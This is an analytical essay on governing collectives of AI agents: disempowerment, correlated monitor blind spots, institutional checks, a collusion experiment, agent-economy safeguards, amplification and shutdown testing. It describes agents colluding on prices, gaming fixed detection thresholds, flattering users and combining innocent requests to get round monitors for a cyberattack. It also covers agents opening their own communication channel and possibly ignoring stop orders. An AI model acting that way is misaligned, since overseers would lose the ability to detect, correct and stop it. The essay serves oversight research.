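*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about making AI agents accountable, regards politics as the main protection because people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. The right to vote does not depend on having a job. But Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice, for drafting laws and eventually for implementing them. Elections would then change what a government does only if the AI systems reliably carried out the result.

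### Who would lose power

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most detailed criticism. It first argues that people will still own capital even if wages disappear, so if AIs earn nothing, all income will go to people. If AIs do earn something, governments can tax it. The podcaster Rob Wiblin raised the same point in an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors.

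Defenders reply that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments has nothing to fall back on. Ownership may also become a formality. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government sets or spends them. The comparison is imperfect because English monarchs lost much of their power in a civil war and a revolution, and knew they were losing it.

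The essay's stronger objection is that it is less clear why the most powerful people would lose control than why everyone else would. Most people own little capital, so the argument points to a world in which a few owners and officials control nearly everything. If those few had loyal and truthful AIs, the AIs would warn them, and the group would be small enough to coordinate. The essay's guess is that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

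One reply is that an AI may serve an institution rather than the person who nominally runs it, as staff often do already. The essay also offers its own scenario in which everyone loses. About 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Truthful assistants are available, but their users lose influence each year. The essay describes the scenario as more convincing than expected, although it relies on partly misaligned AI.

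Another objection is that people will see a slow decline coming and act. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out conflict and organised resistance, which have often redirected technologies in the past. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But strikes and protests work best while institutions still need people, which may also be when the evidence of harm is weakest.

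*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that many reasonable decisions to delegate to AI could together weaken the institutions that let people challenge it. It adds that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment. The loss of influence would be permanent only if people also lost every realistic way of regaining it.

Predicting that power will become concentrated takes fewer assumptions than predicting that everyone will be disempowered. Concentrated power would still be enough to make an economy or a state pursue aims that most of its members don't share.

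### Whether agents would check one another

A world with many AI agents might seem safer than one with a single agent, because the agents could catch one another's mistakes and misconduct. Suppose three monitors each detect 80 per cent of harmful actions, and one alarm is enough to stop an action. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.8 per cent of harmful actions (0.2³).

Now suppose the monitors share training that leaves them all unable to detect the same 10 per cent of harmful actions. Each still detects 80 per cent overall, so testing one monitor would give the same result as before. But the three together now miss about 10.1 per cent, and a thousand would still miss 10 per cent.

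AI monitors may share blind spots even if they come from different companies, since panels of models from several companies made many of the same errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved.

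Monitors that can see each other's verdicts may also follow the majority. The experiments by De Marzo and colleagues suggest that this is most dangerous when each agent's own view is weak. An agent strongly disposed to object may hold out, much as the Gemma agents did on renewable energy.

Sometimes no single agent does anything a monitor would flag. Jørgensen and colleagues note that agents might combine harmless individual abilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. If one agent lists the software a company uses, another looks up known faults in it and a third writes a test program, each request may look innocent, and a monitor would have to see all three to have a chance of recognising the attack.

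A monitor that recognises a problem also needs a reason to report it and the power to stop it. Two pricing programs that profit from high prices have no reason to expose each other, but a competitor that could win their customers has one. In the Hugging Face incident, about 500 agents on the message board stayed out of the attack, but it still went ahead.

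## Proposals for keeping collectives under human control

Developers mostly try to make AI safe one model at a time. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas liken this to a parent correcting a child, and argue that it can't scale to billions of agents that interact mostly with each other. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, which relies on roles, procedures, and checks and balances more than on each agent's good character.

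### Roles and opposed powers

Evans and his co-authors want AI agents to have roles like those in a courtroom, with people in some of them. Judges, attorneys and jurors have known duties, and a trial can be fair whoever fills the roles, partly because each side has a reason to expose the other's errors. In government, AI systems with different assigned values would check one another and the systems that companies use.

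One of their examples is a labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring system. Suppose the system screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and invites 300 of the men and 210 of the women to interview. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators have used since 1978, a group's selection rate shouldn't fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is 21% and the men's is 30%, a ratio of 0.7, which is below the threshold. The auditor therefore sends the system pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the women's versions do worse, qualifications can't explain the gap. An official then decides on a penalty, and the company can appeal to a court.

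The company could defeat the first check by inviting 30 more women, which raises the ratio to exactly 0.8, and then hiring none of them. The auditor might run on the same underlying model as the hiring system and miss the same things. Or the department's leaders might not want it to find anything.

Evans and his co-authors argue that other institutions should audit the auditors. This doesn't have to require an endless chain of auditors, because others can check their work. When an auditor examines a company's hiring system, for example, the company has a reason to contest false alarms, and rejected applicants have a reason to point out faults the auditor missed. An inspector can also test the auditor on hiring systems with known faults. All of them need access to the records, and someone needs the power to act on what they find.

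Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so nobody knows how many of the others broke it. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city agency enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same group. The comptroller caught the agency's failure, but more than two years after enforcement began.

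*AgentCity* (2026) applies the separation of powers to agents. Some agents make rules, others do the work and a third branch judges disputes, and each branch sees only part of the records. Agents set budgets and deadlines, while people set the rules for evaluating agents. *Governance by Design* (2026) goes further and lists sixteen institutions that a society of agents would need, on the grounds that human societies need courts and political bodies as well as markets.

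These designs assume that a good institution works regardless of what goes on inside its agents. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) observes that researchers in this tradition have mostly built systems on this assumption without testing it. Human institutions give some reason to doubt it, since a court needs both sound procedures and jurors who can follow the evidence.

### Written rules and enforced rules

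*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on institutional rules for AI agents. Two AI-run firms sell the same two products and repeatedly choose how much of each to make. If each firm specialises in one product, both avoid competing and can charge more.

The researchers ran this market 90 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the firms' written instructions banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored the production figures, issued public warnings, and fined offenders between 35 and 100 per cent of a round's profit.

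| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Warnings and fines | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The ban made little difference, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Under the third condition, the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, so most firms changed their behavior only after a warning or a fine.

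The program detected collusion partly by measuring how concentrated the market was and how far each firm had specialised, and the researchers scored collusion with the same two measures. This weakens the result, because some firms may have learned to avoid the measured pattern without competing any harder. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, which suggests some real competition, but fines may account for part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that markets with more than two firms remain untested.

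In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) applies the same approach to science, where agents can already produce results faster than people can check them. Under one of his rules, an agent's operator would earn credits by reviewing other people's papers and spend them to submit new ones. The credits would belong to the operator because an operator could swap an agent with a bad record for a fresh copy. Operators might still write careless reviews or trade favourable ones, so he suggests reviewing the reviews.

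Törnberg proposes testing whether rules made for people also work on agents. Matched populations of agents would get the same tasks under different rules, an experiment nobody can run on human societies. He has also built a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, that follows five of his seven principles, but he reports no results from it yet.

### Rules for agent economies

Most agents will probably work for different owners and trade with one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers what happens if AGI first appears in such a network, as a "patchwork" of agents that can each do only part of what a person can. Nobody would have built this AGI on purpose, so no developer would be testing it. The paper proposes four layers of defence: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

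Suppose a small firm's agent is looking for another agent to process the firm's payroll. A registry links the second agent's unforgeable digital identity to its legal owner, and a reputation system shows its past work. The second agent deposits a bond, does the job and is paid once an independent AI judge approves the result. If it leaks the data, it loses the bond, and a tamper-proof log helps investigators trace the fault. Its owner may be liable and may then have to pay more for insurance.

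The bond has to be large if detection is poor. If an agent could gain £100 by cheating and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the bond must exceed £500 for cheating to lose money on average. If the chance is 2 per cent, the bond must exceed £5,000. Small owners may be unable to afford that, so requiring bonds could leave the market to large companies.

To stop failures from spreading, Tomašev and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, which slow or halt trading when activity looks dangerous. A companion paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), uses the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in US share prices, as a warning of what fast agents might do. Stock exchanges have since added more circuit breakers. But when China introduced a market-wide one in January 2016, it closed the market twice in four days, and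 regulators suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading halted, something agents could do much faster.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping some limits secret, because agents may learn to stay just below a known limit. Secret limits conflict with the fines experiment, in which every rule was public. They also conflict with a right to appeal, since an owner can hardly contest a shutdown without being told what triggered it.

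The companion paper also proposes separating the agent economy from the human one, perhaps with its own currency, so that a crash in one doesn't spread to the other. Complete separation would make the agents useless, because their value comes from tasks like booking real hotels and running real experiments. Partial separation is hard to arrange, because each company gains by connecting its own agents to everything and no single company controls how connected the whole economy becomes.

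Another of its proposals is to give every user the same budget of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The aim is for no user to prefer someone else's bundle of resources. But the contest would still be unequal, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys.

As with any set of monitors, combining these defences adds protection only if their failures are largely unrelated, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. No one has tested the whole system, and many of its parts don't exist yet.

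### Building a capable system from supervised parts

Iterated amplification addresses a different problem, how people can train an AI to do work too complicated for them to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes dividing hard questions into parts that people can handle. The result would be a capable collective that people had supervised at every step.

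Take the question of whether the company's hiring system discriminates against women. A person can't answer it by reading a million records, but can divide it:

1. Do women with the same qualifications receive fewer invitations?
2. Does the system use information that reveals an applicant's sex?
3. Does that information affect its decisions?

The person gives each part to a copy of an AI assistant, which may divide it again. The copy given the second question might ask which fields the system reads, and then whether each field differs between men and women. One copy reports that the system reads the names of sports clubs, and another that these names often reveal an applicant's sex. A third changes only the club's name on some applications and finds that the scores change. The person combines the answers and concludes that the system discriminates.

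After this round of amplification, developers train a new model to give, in a single step, the answer that the person and the copies reached together. In the next round, the person works with copies of the new model, which can take on larger parts of the task. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the current model also inspect the new model during training.

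The method assumes that small parts contain everything that matters. If the system penalises a career break only when the applicant took it between the ages of 28 and 38 and lives near a school, assistants that each examine one field may find nothing wrong. Errors can also accumulate. If a question is divided into 125 parts, all of which must be answered correctly, and each answer has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the final answer will be right only about 28 per cent of the time.

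Christiano and colleagues tested the method on algorithmic problems. One was like finding where a card ends up after the same shuffle has been repeated eight times. The system can solve this through two smaller questions, where the card is after four shuffles and where a card in that position goes after four more. The model learned to solve such problems without seeing the correct final answers. But a program supplied the smaller questions, and the researchers had chosen problems with a known way to divide them.

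A harder test came in 2021, when OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls this an early success for decomposition on realistic tasks. But readers who knew the books rated the summaries as highly as an average human one only about 5 per cent of the time, and many summaries read like lists of events. Some of the failure may have been because the model was weak by current standards. Still, a reader of separate passages might miss a theme that runs through a novel.

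*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, finds that human-designed ways of dividing a task work well when the procedure is familiar, as in designing, writing and testing software, but adapt poorly to unusual cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that the question of which tasks can be usefully divided "remains open", and that all such methods ultimately depend on a human whose judgement can fail. Iterated amplification is therefore well suited to routine audits but unproven on problems that require a new idea.

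### Helping people agree on what they want

Amplification helps people judge answers, but a large group must also decide what it wants from AI. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied the conditions for fair public debate.

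Small groups in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person wrote an opinion privately. A language model drafted several statements that the group might share, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used a voting rule to pick a statement that should appeal to the group as a whole. Members criticised it in writing, the system revised it, and they voted on the result.

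The study involved more than 5,000 people, including a citizens' assembly of 200 chosen to resemble the British population. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement among participants also rose by about eight percentage points on the study's measure, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions. The revised statements gave dissenters' criticisms more weight than was proportional to the number of dissenters.

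The 56 per cent preference for the machine over human mediators is modest, and those mediators were not professionals. The machine didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false, much as Lorenz's students converged without becoming more accurate. Whoever runs such a system could influence the outcome through the drafts it offers, and participants would have trouble noticing. One safeguard would be to let rival mediators draft statements from the same opinions.

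The language model in the study is now very old, but public bodies have begun to use related methods. In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents for ideas about the city's next 25 years. Almost 8,000 people, about a tenth of the population, voted more than a million times on some 4,000 proposals, which Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise. More than half of the proposals had the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. That is a striking amount of agreement, but the participants chose themselves, and supporting a proposal is easier than funding it. The city's leaders received the results as non-binding advice.

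### Testing a group before releasing it

If a group of agents can do things its members can't, a developer who tests only the members may approve a dangerous group. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. To detect a shared aim rather than an ability, testers would have to change the agents' circumstances, as in Jørgensen and colleagues' test. For instance, they could change how a test is scored and see whether the group reorganises itself the way a single agent seeking a high score would.

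People overseeing a collective should test whether they can stop it. An agent may have handed parts of its job to others, so halting that agent may not halt the work. A useful test would be to shut down a few agents without warning, then check whether the rest obey a general order to stop or carry on and replace them.

Testers should run each test on the same agents with and without a way to communicate. Nobody made this comparison for the Hugging Face attack. *Where Reliability Lives* describes an experiment called POLIS that records attempted violations separately from successful ones. Otherwise, a group that tried to break out and failed would look as safe as one that never tried. Törnberg adds that testers should score ability and obedience separately, since a new rule might improve one and weaken the other.

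Cost is a serious obstacle to testing. If a group does something dangerous in 1 per cent of runs, testers need 299 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At the outside estimate of $22 million for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, 299 runs of that size would cost about $6.6 billion. Small groups are cheaper to test, but larger ones may behave differently. A population of separately owned agents also keeps changing after release, so monitoring has to continue for as long as they operate.

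### One directed system or many separate agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can write rules for payments and messages, whereas a model's internal reasoning is hard to inspect. The argument is reasonable for transactions that pass through official channels, but in July the agents made their own channel. Each agent in a network also has internal reasoning that is hard to inspect.

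| | One centrally directed system | Many separately owned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The developer can see all of it, and outsiders see what the developer shows them | Many people see a part each |
| Speed | One order can start or stop everything | Owners must agree, or obey a common authority |
| Power | Lies with whoever directs the system | Spreads out, unless a few firms supply the models |

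Access to every message is not enough for overseers to understand what a collective is doing, because there can be too many messages to read. At one message a minute, a person would need about 29 working weeks to read the 70,000 that the agents exchanged over six days in July, and more than 20 years to read the 2.7 million about Navier–Stokes. Overseers will therefore need AI to read the records, and will depend on its judgement about what to show them.

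A centrally directed system is easier to stop than one with many separate owners, provided that the person in charge wants to stop it. If 1,000 owners each have a 99 per cent chance of obeying an order to shut down their agents, about ten will disobey. But a bad instruction from the centre reaches every part of a directed system at once, while separate owners may refuse it.

Separate ownership spreads power less than it appears to if most of the agents run on models from two or three companies, because those companies could change the behaviour of millions of agents with one update. The safeguards for agent economies also need some central functions, such as the identity registry and the authority to halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of them. Splitting these functions among several independent bodies would make this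 harder but would also slow emergency decisions.

### Control by developers and control by the public

A developer has technical control of a group of agents if it can train, direct and stop them. The public controls the group only if the people the group affects can change its aims or limits, for example through laws, courts or elected officials. Developers could have complete technical control and use it against everyone else's interests, so technical control doesn't guarantee public control. Public control still depends on it, because a legislature can order a shutdown that no engineer knows how to carry out.

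Many proposals leave unclear which kind they would provide. AgentCity gives the final say to "human principals", who might be the public or the agents' owners. Törnberg says more explicitly that the people who set the aims must answer to those affected. He also points out that an experiment can show whether agents follow an aim, but not whether anyone had the right to set it.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model, then trained a small model on the results. The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models, but the participants could not require it to adopt the others.
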